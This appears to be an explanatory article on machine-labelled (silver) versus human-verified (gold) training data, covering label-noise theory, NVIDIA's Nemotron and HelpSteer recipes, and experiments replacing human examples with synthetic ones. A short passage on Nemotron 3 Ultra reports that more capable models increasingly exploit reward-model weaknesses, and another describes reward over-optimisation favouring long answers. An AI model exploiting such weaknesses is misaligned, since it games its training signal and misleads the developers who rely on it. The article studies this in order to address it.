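# Silver and gold training data: large machine-labelled sets for fine-tuning and small human-verified sets for reward models

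## What silver and gold labels are, and how errors in them affect training

Language models learn much of what they do well from labelled data, such as questions paired with good answers, pairs of answers with the better one marked, and passages sorted into categories. People who know the subject are slow and expensive labellers. A language model, a hand-written rule or a vote among several programs can label hundreds of thousands of items for very little money, but will usually get more of them wrong.

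A gold label is one that a competent person made or checked under a written protocol, while a silver label is one that a machine made and no person checked individually. Developers often use plentiful silver labels for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained model imitates examples, and scarce gold labels for the reward model, which scores a model's answers and so steers its later training. Whether this division makes sense depends at least as much on how the machine's mistakes are distributed as on how many it makes.

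Gold labels can be wrong too, although people treat them as the truth. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests for language models, examined questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the published key. An automated verifier judged the key wrong in 238 of 998 such cases (24%) and right in 653. Two people then checked 50 of the verifier's judgments and agreed with 46. Because the audit looked only at suspicious questions, the 24% is not an estimate of how often such keys are wrong overall.

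### Where the terms come from

Researchers in biomedical text mining were early users of the term "silver standard". They trained and tested their programs on gold standard corpora, collections of abstracts in which experts had marked every gene or disease name by hand. These corpora rarely contained more than a few thousand documents. In February 2010, *CALBC silver standard corpus* (Rebholz-Schuhmann, Yepes and colleagues, 2010) described an alternative from the CALBC project, whose partners merged the output of several automatic taggers by a voting scheme. *The CALBC Silver Standard Corpus for Biomedical Named Entities* (Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2010), a conference paper from that spring, describes how four groups ran their taggers over 150,000 abstracts on immunology. An annotation went into the corpus if at least two taggers had marked nearly the same stretch of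 text. This yielded 1.25 million annotations for genes and proteins alone.

Hahn, Tomanek and colleagues (2010), in *A Proposal for a Configurable Silver Standard*, had one biologist annotate 3,236 abstracts for genes and proteins and compared the taggers' votes with those annotations. Under the two-vote rule, about 86% of the marked names were at least partly right, and the corpus caught about 65% of the names the biologist had marked. A three-vote rule raised precision to about 95% but caught less than half of the biologist's names. A stricter voting rule therefore produces fewer wrong labels but misses more names, and choosing a rule sensibly requires some gold labels. No gold standard existed for the CALBC corpus as a whole, and *Overview of DrugProt task at BioCreative VII* later called its quality unclear for that reason.

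"Gold" and "silver" do not mean the same thing in every project. The Parallel Meaning Bank is a collection of translated texts with formal representations of their meaning. Abzianidze, Bjerva and colleagues (2017), in *The Parallel Meaning Bank*, grade each of its annotation layers gold, silver or bronze. A layer is gold if a person checked it, silver if it includes at least one manual correction, and bronze if it includes none. On that scale the CALBC corpus would be bronze. Most of the Meaning Bank was bronze too. For one layer of English annotation, 316 documents were gold, 17,479 silver and 267,359 bronze. Tekumalla and Banda (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models and Weak Supervision for Social Media data annotation*, call mixtures of gold and silver "electrum".

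Recent datasets with labels from language models mostly use "silver" in the CALBC sense. *CroissantMiner* (2026), which extracts structured descriptions of datasets from research papers, has a manually validated gold part and a silver part of 500 papers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated without human review. It warns users not to treat the two as equivalent.

### Human-written, human-labelled, human-verified

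"Human data" can mean three different things. Data is human-written when a person composes the answer to a prompt. It is human-labelled when a person judges something that already exists, by choosing a category or picking the better of two answers, even if a machine produced what is being judged. It is human-verified when a machine proposes a label and a person confirms or corrects it.

The text in a dataset and its labels often come from different sources. A preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with a label for the better one, can consist of two machine-written answers and a human judgement. A large "human preference" dataset may therefore contain almost no text written by people. Human-verified labels can also inherit some of the machine's errors. The checker sees the machine's proposed label first, and is more likely to accept a plausible mistake than to make the same one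 when labelling from scratch.

A single record can have both gold and silver labels. *AHA-Memes* (2026), a dataset for detecting hate in Arabic memes, has about 5,000 human-verified memes and about 66,000 that only Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled. For the 5,000, Gemini also wrote notes on topic, dialect and sentiment, taking the human label as given. Each of those records therefore has a gold label for hatefulness and silver labels for everything else, so a model trained on the dialect field is trained on silver labels.

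### From 150 passages to 21 million articles

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), a study of which language models scientists use, shows how gold and silver labels fit together in practice. Dunivin searched 21 million full-text articles and found 3.6 million occurrences of model names, too many to read by hand. A name alone does not show that a paper used the model. "Solar" usually refers to the sun and only occasionally to a language model called SOLAR, and a paper that names GPT-4 may just be describing someone else's experiment.

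For the question of whether a paper's authors had actually used the model, the work went in four steps:

1. A researcher coded 150 passages by hand. This was the gold set.
2. The coding rules became a prompt, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large language model, labelled the same 150 passages. It matched the researcher on about 92% of them, with an F1 score of 0.94 for the "authors used it" class. (F1 combines the share of positive labels that are right with the share of true positives found; 1 is perfect.)
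3. DeepSeek labelled 1,500 passages, 1,110 as use and 390 as non-use. This was the silver set.
4. SciBERT, a much smaller model pretrained on scientific text, learned from the 1,500 silver labels and then classified the whole collection. On silver passages held out from its training it matched DeepSeek 89% of the time, with an F1 of 0.93.

The scores of 0.94 and 0.93 measure different things. Agreement with gold measures how well DeepSeek reproduces a researcher's judgement, while agreement with silver measures how well SciBERT reproduces DeepSeek's labels, including the mistakes. Dunivin therefore reports them separately. Neither score measures how often SciBERT agrees with the researcher, which is what a reader of the final statistics would most like to know.

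If DeepSeek's error rate of about 8% and SciBERT's 11% rate of disagreement with DeepSeek both hold on the same passages, SciBERT's true accuracy could be anywhere from 81% to 97%. With only two possible labels, SciBERT is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong DeepSeek label. It is therefore wrong on only about 3% of passages if it disagrees with all of DeepSeek's mistakes, and on about 19% if it disagrees with none of them. These figures don't include the sampling error from a gold set of 150 passages. Running SciBERT on gold passages would narrow the range.

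The same ambiguity arose fifteen years earlier in CALBC, which invited other teams to reproduce its silver corpus. *Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard* (Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2011) reports that the two best entries, both trained on the corpus, scored 85% and 86% on average, while the four taggers whose votes had created it scored between 67% and 76%. These scores show that the silver labels were consistent enough to learn, but not whether the trained systems were any better at finding genes.

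### What the labels train

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. Each training example pairs a prompt with a desired answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token (a word or piece of a word) of that answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model gets no separate signal for whether the answer is correct, so it learns to produce any errors in the answer along with the rest.

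A reward model learns to give scores. Typically it is a language model with a modified last layer, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. People find it hard to assign such numbers consistently and much easier to say which of two answers is better, so the training data consists of preference pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects the two:

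P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and e here is the constant 2.718…

If the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, the difference is 1. Since sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, the model predicts that a judge will prefer A 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Training raises the probability of the recorded label by pushing the score gap in its favour, with a strength equal to the probability the model had given the opposite label. Here, a label favouring A widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, and a label favouring B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. A reversed label therefore has the strongest effect on pairs that the model was most confidently right about.

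Once trained, the reward model ranks outputs or supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, the simplest use, a language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

Papers use the phrase "gold reward model" in two senses. Sometimes it means a reward model trained on data that people verified. In simulation studies it means a large reward model used in place of human labellers. It labels preference pairs for training smaller reward models and is later used to evaluate them. This setup lets the experimenter know the "true" score of every answer and reverse an exact share of the labels. But those scores come from a model, so by the definitions above every label in such an experiment is silver.

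### Four patterns of error

Label noise is any disagreement between the recorded label and the correct one. The simplest pattern is random noise, where every label has the same independent chance of being wrong.

With class-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the correct answer. Tekumalla and Banda asked GPT-4 to separate tweets in which people reported their own COVID-19 vaccination from general chatter about vaccines. Compared with gold labels, it was right on 81% of the 2,454 self-reports and 93% of the 19,946 chatter tweets. The other 7% of the chatter is about 1,400 tweets. If GPT-4 labelled all of those as self-reports, along with the 1,983 it correctly identified, about 41% of its self-report labels would be wrong. An overall accuracy of 92% can therefore hide a high error rate in the labels for a rare class.

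Instance-dependent noise varies with the example itself, and usually hard or ambiguous items fare worst. In Dunivin's gold set DeepSeek recognised the authors' own use of a model very well, but on passages that described use by other researchers its F1 was only 0.47. (There were six such passages, so the figure is rough.)

Instance-dependent noise becomes systematic error when the labeller is wrong more often than right on some recognisable kind of example. Asking the same source again then repeats the mistake, and asking several sources helps only if they err on different examples. The CALBC taggers drew on the same reference dictionaries for genes, species and diseases, so all of them could easily have missed a term that a dictionary lacked. Language models also share errors. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the votes of 21 model judges were worth about as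 much as 2.6 independent votes.

### The price of random flips

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) is a classical analysis of how much random label noise harms learning. The learner must pick the right yes-or-no rule from a finite list, using examples whose labels are reversed independently with probability e, below one half. It picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

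Take a rule that is truly wrong on a share d of cases. It disagrees with a noisy label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. The expected rate of disagreement is

d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees at rate e. Every other rule disagrees more often, so with enough examples the correct rule still wins. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, puts this as random noise preserving the expected ordering of the candidates. What the noise does is shrink the distance between them. At 20% flips, a rule that is wrong on a tenth of cases disagrees with 26% of the labels and the correct rule with 20%, a gap of six points where clean labels would show ten. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with one over its square, and so the labels needed grow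 by a factor of about

1 / (1 − 2e)².

Angluin and Laird's bound contains this factor, and later work shows that no method can avoid it. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that even a learner with quantum access to the data needs a number of examples that grows with 1/(1 − 2e)². These results give the rate of growth but not exact constants, so the figures below are approximate.

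| Share of labels flipped at random | (1 − 2e)² | 100,000 noisy labels are worth about |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 81,000 clean ones |
| 10% | 0.64 | 64,000 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 36,000 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 4,000 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 1,000 |

Reversed labels shrink the score gaps in a reward model in the same way. Suppose judges would prefer A to B 73% of the time. With 20% of labels reversed, the data show A preferred only 64% of the time, and the best-fitting score gap falls from 1 to about 0.57. With 40% reversed, it falls to about 0.19. A still scores higher than B in both cases, but it takes many more pairs to be sure of it.

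If errors were random, silver labels would nearly always be the better buy. Tekumalla and Banda paid $2,743 for about 1.5 million labels from GPT models, and estimated that the same job would cost about $37,000 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. At those prices, machine labels would be the cheaper way to reach a given accuracy until about 36% of them were wrong, assuming the human workers made no errors.

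Their experiment also shows that training can average out some of the errors in silver labels. COVID-Twitter-BERT, a small model fine-tuned on 750,000 tweets with silver labels from GPT models, beat GPT-4 when both were scored against the gold labels. It got 83% of self-reports right, compared with 81% for GPT-4, and 95% of chatter, compared with 93%. A student model can beat its teacher when some of the teacher's errors are random. The gain was only two or three points, though, and the student still missed one self-report in six. The experiment does not show how much of that remaining error came from the labels and how much came from the student's own limits.

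### Errors that volume cannot remove

The derivation depends on every label having the same chance of being wrong. Angluin and Laird give a small example where this fails. Items are of two kinds, a and b, and the correct label for both is "yes". Nine items in ten are b, and their labels are wrong 48% of the time. The rest are a, and their labels are wrong 60% of the time. On average 49.2% of labels are wrong, which, by the formula, enough data could overcome. But the correct rule, "always yes", disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while the false rule "yes for b, no for a" disagrees with only 47.2%, so the false rule fits better. With a hundred labels, the correct rule might still fit better by chance, but with a million the learner will almost surely settle on the false rule and be wrong about every a, a tenth of all items.

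More data does not help in the example because the flip rate for a is above one half. If both rates were below one half, even at quite different levels, the correct rule would still have the lowest expected disagreement with the labels, and more data would help. A developer can therefore compensate for a labeller that is less accurate on hard items, but still usually right, by collecting more labels. More labels will not remove the error caused by a labeller that is usually wrong on some kind of item. The average error rate does not show which kind of labeller a developer has. In the worst case, learning can tolerate very few bad examples. Angluin and Laird cite a result of Kearns and Li that, for a very wide class of problems, no learning method can succeed if an adversary controls a share of the examples as large as the error one is willing to accept.

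Machine labellers make systematic errors, though not adversarial ones. Suppose a model that compares answers prefers the longer one whenever both sound competent, and that this reverses the correct label on 5% of pairs. Ten times as many pairs from the same model contain ten times as many reversals, and a student model trained on them learns to treat length as quality. Testing the student on held-out silver labels will not expose the problem, because those labels contain the same error and the student scores higher by reproducing it. Detecting the error requires gold labels on pairs where both answers sound competent but the shorter one is better.

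The floor probably matters more for a reward model than for a fine-tuned one. A model fine-tuned on flawed examples makes the mistake about as often as the occasion for it comes up, whereas a reward model's scores are maximised by other procedures. Best-of-N, for example, picks the highest-scoring of N answers, so when N is large it tends to pick answers that the reward model overrates for their length.

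## NVIDIA's Nemotron and HelpSteer: synthetic fine-tuning data with a small human-labelled reward set

In June 2024 NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B, a family of language models, and published in unusual detail how it had turned the pretrained model into an assistant. The models are long out of date, but their training is still the clearest public example of using silver labels for fine-tuning and gold labels for the reward model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) says that humans annotated about 20,000 examples. Half were used for supervised fine-tuning, and the other half, called HelpSteer2, were used to train the reward model and for preference training. Machines generated more than 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training.

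The sizes of the training sets roughly bear this out.

| Training stage | Examples | What decided which examples to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | about 10,000 pairs | human ratings |
| Fine-tuning on code | about 800,000 | a language model grading each problem and solution |
| General fine-tuning | 200,000 | for the synthetic dialogues, the reward model |
| First preference stage | 160,000 pairs | answer keys, checking programs or the reward model |
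| Second preference stage | 300,000 pairs | the same, with a looser quality filter |

The last four rows total 1.46 million examples, of which 20,000 is 1.4%. More than half of them are code, and without those the human share would be about 3%. The 20,000 also seems to include only data NVIDIA collected for this model. The training mix included public datasets with human annotations, such as questions about financial reports, and many prompts were real requests people typed into chatbots.

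### From prompts to a trained model

NVIDIA first generated prompts by having Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral, list topics and subtopics and then write questions and writing tasks about them. The first drafts were usually too short, so Mixtral rewrote them to be more specific. Some prompts included an instruction that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. NVIDIA added real user prompts, which were harder on average, and split all the prompts into two sets with no overlap, one for fine-tuning and one for preference training.

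To make fine-tuning dialogues, NVIDIA had a model play both the user and the assistant for three turns per conversation. The reward model, trained on 10,000 human-labelled pairs, then scored every dialogue, and NVIDIA discarded those below a threshold. The human labels therefore influenced the selection of a far larger body of text that no person had read.

For the preference pairs, several intermediate models answered each prompt. If the prompt had an answer key or a checking program, NVIDIA used that to decide which answer was better. For most prompts, which had neither, NVIDIA at first asked an LLM judge to compare the two answers twice, in both orders, and kept the pair only if the verdict stayed the same. Later it switched to the reward model, which was more accurate on the "Chat-Hard" part of RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer. On these pairs, which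 are hard to tell apart, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the LLM judge 54%.

That 33-point gap makes LLM judges look worse than they were. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best general-purpose model in the same report's benchmark table, scored 80.6% on Chat-Hard, 6.5 points below the reward model. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 74% and 75%. NVIDIA had a legal reason to avoid these stronger judges, because their providers' terms forbid using outputs to develop competing models.

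Fine-tuning came next, first on code and then on everything else. The first preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a reward model scoring its answers along the way. DPO widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, even when the rejected one is nearly as good. NVIDIA's second stage, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), gives that gap a target. Let a be the gap according to the model in training:

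a = β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability before this stage, and β is a constant. Let b be the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. RPO penalises the distance between sigmoid(a) and sigmoid(b). If the reward model scores the answers 3.0 and 2.8, the target is a 55% preference for the first, while scores of 3.5 and 0.5 give a target of 95%. This avoids penalising good answers that narrowly lost. It also means the model learns the size of the reward model's mistakes as well as their direction.

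The model followed 61.7% of the prompts in IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, after DPO and 79.9% after three rounds of RPO. Its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 88.5% to 92.3%. Many of the preference pairs for these skills were judged with programs and answer keys, so the gains can't all be due to the human-labelled reward model.

NVIDIA ran the whole cycle more than once. It trained an intermediate Nemotron model on data generated by Mixtral. That model surpassed Mixtral and then generated better data for its successor. NVIDIA concluded that a teacher model's quality does not limit its student's. However, the student started from a stronger pretrained model, so this effect differs from the one in Tekumalla and Banda's work, where a small classifier beat GPT-4 because random errors averaged out.

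### How people labelled HelpSteer2

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe the human-labelled reward set in *HelpSteer2*. They took more than 95% of the prompts from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations, and paired each prompt with two answers from different sources. Humans labelled the answers, but machines wrote 94% of them.

Annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three were more than two points apart on helpfulness. Answers had an average of 3.41 annotators each. About 1,000 people in the United States did the work through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and every annotation went through at least two human reviews.

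Agreement between annotators was poor at first. The team measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They used a version that counts a four-point disagreement sixteen times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and quality control, and to 0.791 after a last round of filtering. Kappa for coherence never exceeded 0.428.

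Some of that rise comes from selection. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best, removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and then dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which raters still differed by more than two points. Filters like these raise kappa whether or not the remaining ratings are correct. They also remove contested cases, from which a reward model would learn the most if those cases have a right answer. In total, the vendor and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations and kept 10,681 prompts with two rated answers each. The set is tiny compared with the more than one million comparisons that Meta disclosed for Llama 2, but each pair was expensive.

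The reward model, built on Nemotron-4's pretrained model, outputs one number for each of five attributes, and a weighted sum combines them into a single score. Verbosity has a negative weight, which counters the bias toward long answers often found in machine judges. The human ratings showed little sign of this bias, since helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.06 with verbosity, compared with 0.94 with correctness.

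With this design the model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the best result at the time. The team had searched for the weights that did best on RewardBench itself, but using the helpfulness score alone would have lowered the result by only one point.

Holding the pretrained model fixed gives a better test of the data. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B, Meta's open model, separately on four human-labelled datasets. It scored 88.8% with HelpSteer2, 79.1% with Open Assistant, 73.9% with HH-RLHF and 66.1% with the first HelpSteer. HH-RLHF has about ten times as many pairs as HelpSteer2, and the first HelpSteer had only one annotator per answer. Careful labelling may well explain much of HelpSteer2's lead, although it also had newer prompts and answers from stronger models.

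The comparison doesn't settle whether the careful labels had to come from people. ArmoRM, a reward model trained with GPT-4-generated data, scored 90.8% overall using a pretrained model about a ninth the size of Llama 3 70B. The Llama 3 70B version trained on HelpSteer2 scored higher on Chat-Hard, by 80.3% to 76.8%, but lower overall. By mid-2024, machine-made data could already produce a competitive reward model, at least by this benchmark.

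### More labels, from specialists

The HelpSteer2 team removed prompts that contained code or were in languages other than English, because its annotators were not programmers and worked only in English. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added both kinds in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has 40,476 comparisons, up from 9,125 in the intermediate release, HelpSteer2-Preference. About 46% of the comparisons are general, 22% concern code in 14 programming languages, 20% are in 13 natural languages other than English, and 12% concern science, engineering and mathematics.

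More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Annotators for science needed a relevant degree, those for code needed work experience as software engineers, and those for other languages had to be fluent in them. They compared two answers on a scale that ran from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and justified each choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not consult a language model, which could have introduced the machine errors the set is meant to avoid. Three to five people judged each pair, and the filtering again kept the three who agreed most closely. Kappa was 0.890, only slightly above the earlier release's 0.878, so the new release improves mainly on coverage rather than agreement.

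Gold labels from different vendors differ somewhat. Scale AI's annotators mostly rated one answer clearly "better", while the ratings from Translated, which handled the other languages, were clustered at or near "about equal". The researchers suspect that the vendors trained their annotators differently, though easier prompts could also explain the gap.

Wang and colleagues had by then stopped using RewardBench because the best models scored above 95% and some of its pairs could be judged without checking the content. In mathematics, for example, correct and incorrect solutions were formatted differently. GPT-4 had also chosen the "right" answer for some Chat-Hard pairs, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. These flaws make ArmoRM's result less impressive, along with the 93.7% that Nemotron's reward model had scored on reasoning without any code in its human-labelled data.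 On RM-Bench, a harder replacement, a reward model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 82.4%, against 70.1% for the previous best. It scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, another test of how well models judge answers.

The other evidence for using human specialists was fairly indirect. The researchers noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists despite having the strongest models, and said they knew of no evidence on how models playing the role of specialists would compare. The hiring is evidence of what those companies believed in 2025, but it is weaker evidence than a test comparing human and machine labels on the same pairs.

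### What the newer Nemotron models do

By December 2025 NVIDIA was fine-tuning on far more machine-made data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes over 18 million samples, with most answers coming from other companies' open models. NVIDIA filtered formal proofs with a compiler, code for graphics chips with numerical tests, and simulated conversations with LLM judges. Its audits also found that some teacher models occasionally wrote as if on behalf of a particular nation or party, and it removed those samples by searching for phrases such as "our values".

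Nano's reward model was generative: it wrote out its reasoning about two answers before scoring each from 1 to 5 and ranking the pair from 1 to 6. In training it lost a point for every point by which it missed a human score or ranking, and ten for breaking the output format. If people rated the answers 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the model predicted 4 and 3 with a ranking of 3, its reward was −2. Under this kind of penalty, the best prediction is the median label for similar cases. A few outlying ratings therefore have little effect on the model, but it still learns any bias that most raters share.

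This reward model's data was no longer purely gold. NVIDIA combined HelpSteer3 with synthetic safety data and part of a set of about 140,000 votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. Arena's votes are human, but visitors follow no written protocol. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which covers a related model, describes reusing the same mixture.

The number of human comparisons has grown, but probably more slowly than the fine-tuning set. Human comparisons rose from about 10,000 in 2024 to at least 40,000, and perhaps well over 100,000 with the Arena votes. Fine-tuning samples rose from one million to more than 18 million over the same period. The ratio of human comparisons to fine-tuning samples therefore went from about 1% to between 0.2% and 1%.

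The reports from 2026 suggest that the absolute number has kept growing. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller one, so NVIDIA enlarged both the reward model and its training data. NVIDIA does not say how much of the new data came from people. For the chat part of Ultra's fine-tuning set, an earlier reward model picked the best of several machine-written answers. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), NVIDIA switched its main teacher for reasoning data from DeepSeek V4 Pro to Kimi K3 and added "newly collected preference data" for reward modelling.

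Human-labelled comparisons also shape less of the training than they once did. For mathematics, code and tool use, the newer models learn mostly from rewards supplied by a program or an answer key. In these areas, people are more useful for writing problems than for judging answers. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA started from 565 finance questions written by experts, varied them across companies and years, and had models write and select the answers. This produced 366,243 silver question-answer pairs, about 650 for each expert question.

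Experts can also build whole tasks, including a way to grade them, so that their work applies to every attempt a model makes. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on five such datasets from the data company Surge AI, one at a time. Training on the software tasks raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a programming test, from 86.9% to 92.1%. Training on the tool-use tasks reduced how often the model failed to open the inbox or Slack in an office-automation test, from 74% of tasks to 41%. Both gains are over an already trained model, and they came from expert-built tasks rather than example answers or preference labels.

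### The argument for the recipe

NVIDIA says it uses synthetic data because human data is slow and expensive to collect. That explains why it would use few human labels, but not why those labels should go to the reward model. The argument for using them there has four independent premises.

On this view, fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, so its examples need to show the right kind of answer but can contain scattered mistakes. The intermediate Nemotron model fits this view well, since it surpassed Mixtral after training on data Mixtral generated. The main objection is that a teacher model's mistakes are often systematic rather than scattered.

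Errors in a reward model do more damage than errors in fine-tuning data, because later training rewards the model for exploiting them. This problem is known as reward over-optimisation, and NVIDIA's experience with Ultra is direct evidence of it. This doesn't prove that reward labels must come from humans, since people also have biases that a model can exploit. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained mostly on machine labels, is a serious challenge to that conclusion.

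The third premise is that a person can say which of two answers is better much faster than they can write a good one, so the same budget pays for more preference labels than example answers. This is surely true of a short reply to an everyday question. It is less clear for a long program or a scientific argument, where judging properly may take nearly as much expertise as writing, and where HelpSteer3-Preference needed at least three qualified people per pair.

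Finally, a small trusted set can be used to clean a much larger untrusted one. NVIDIA trained a reward model on ten thousand rated pairs and could then use it to score any number of dialogues with little extra effort, so the gold labels also improved the fine-tuning data. But such a filter is dependable only for the kinds of error it learned to recognise from the human labels or from its base model's pretraining.

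## Replacing human examples with machine-made ones in supervised fine-tuning

NVIDIA's recipe relies on the assumption that scattered mistakes in fine-tuning data do little harm. One way to test this is to replace a growing share of a human-made training set with machine-made examples and measure how much worse the fine-tuned model gets. Ashok and May (2024) did this for eight datasets in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*. Four are for fact verification, in which a model decides whether a passage supports a claim. The other four are for answering questions about a passage.

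OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo made the synthetic examples. For each human example, it received that example's passage and three random examples from the human training set, then wrote a new claim or a new question and answer. Ashok and May fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on each mixture of human and synthetic examples. They kept the total number of examples constant and always tested on the original, human-made test questions.

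### A small loss, then a large one

On almost every dataset, the model's performance fell little as synthetic examples replaced up to 90% of the human ones, but fell a lot when they replaced the last 10%. The table shows this for question answering. BLEU measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, from 0 to 100. The last two columns are averages of three runs from a separate experiment with 5,000 training examples.

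| Dataset | All human | 90% synthetic | 100% synthetic | 125 human, 4,875 synthetic | 5,000 synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 | 38.4 | 19.1 |
| FairytaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 | 69.5 | 59.6 |

In the second experiment, 125 human examples (2.5% of the set) improved the score on every dataset in every run. The individual scores are noisy. On ROPES the model did better with 90% synthetic data than with none, and on CoQA 250 human examples gave a lower average than 125. But the drop from replacing the last human examples recurred with GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator, with Mistral 7B as the learner, and with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. It became erratic only when the training set shrank to 1,000 examples.

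The small drop in performance when synthetic examples replace up to 90% of the human ones may be less impressive than it sounds, because Ashok and May don't report how a model performs when trained on only the remaining 10%. If a model can learn most of the task from a few hundred human examples, the synthetic examples, like the human ones they replaced, may add very little.

### How many synthetic examples one human example is worth

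Ashok and May also estimated an exchange rate. They trained models on purely synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted a curve to the scores:

y = a0 + a1 log x

Here x is the number of synthetic examples and y is the score. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set and measured the new score, y*. Solving the equation for x gives the size of the purely synthetic set that should reach the same score:

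x* = exp((y* − a0) / a1)

The difference between x* and the size of the original synthetic set is the number of synthetic examples that the 200 human ones are worth.

Suppose 1,000 synthetic examples give 70% accuracy and each doubling adds two points. If adding 200 human examples raises accuracy to 78%, it would take four doublings, to 16,000 synthetic examples, to match them. The human examples are then worth 15,000 synthetic ones, or 75 each. If accuracy had risen only to 76%, three doublings would have been enough, and each human example would be worth 35. A two-point measurement error therefore changes the estimated value of a human example by a factor of about two, and the effect is larger when each doubling adds less accuracy.

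The estimates do vary a great deal:

| Dataset | Synthetic examples worth 200 human ones (median) | Middle half of the estimates | Per human example |
|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 16,905 | 9,711 to 22,931 | 85 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 3,623 to 21,944 | 30 |
| FairytaleQA | 36,901 | 15,129 to 813,135 | 185 |
| FEVER | 237 | −1,400 to 7,073 | 1 |

On FEVER the model was close to its ceiling, so extra examples of either kind barely changed the score. The highest estimates for FairytaleQA rely on so much extrapolation that Ashok and May advise against taking them literally. WANLI gives the steadiest figures, but GPT-3 wrote its "human" examples, which crowdworkers then revised and labelled. The rate of 85 to one therefore compares machine-written text that people checked with machine-written text that nobody checked. I suspect this makes it more relevant to silver and gold labels.

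To use an exchange rate to choose between human and synthetic examples, a developer has to compare it with their prices. Ashok and May write that human annotation is the better buy on WANLI if a synthetic example costs more than 73 times as much as a human one. They appear to have swapped the two prices. Human annotation is the better buy as long as a human example costs less than a certain multiple of the price of a synthetic one, and according to their table that multiple is about 85 to 88, not 73.

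Actual price ratios fall on both sides of that figure. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human-labelled preference pair costs $1.30. Their synthetic pairs cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries, ratios of roughly 130 and 67 to one. In the e-commerce project of Scarinci and colleagues, running all 21 model judges cost 2.3 cents per product, against 10 to 50 cents for a human label, a ratio of between 4 and 22. At WANLI's exchange rate, human examples would be the better buy at all of these ratios except 130 to one. The tasks are too different for this comparison to settle any real purchase, but a human example can still be worth buying at fifty times the price of a synthetic one.

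The advantage of human examples over synthetic ones applies to the first 200 human examples. In Ashok and May's replacement experiment, swapping half of a human dataset for synthetic data reduced performance only slightly, so by that point one more human example is worth about as much as one more synthetic one, or neither is worth much.

### What the last human examples contribute

A synthetic example can have a wrong label, and its text can be unlike what people write. Experiments that replace human examples with synthetic ones usually change both the labels and the text, so a lower score does not show that wrong labels caused the drop.

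In Ashok and May's experiment, synthetic questions and answers were longer than human ones and copied more wording from the passage. People mostly asked about the beginning of a passage, while GPT-3.5 drew on all parts of it. Without further instructions, GPT-3.5 also made about 90% of its claims true, compared with 33% to 60% in the human datasets. Ashok and May corrected this imbalance by specifying the label in each prompt, which a developer without a human dataset might not know how to do.

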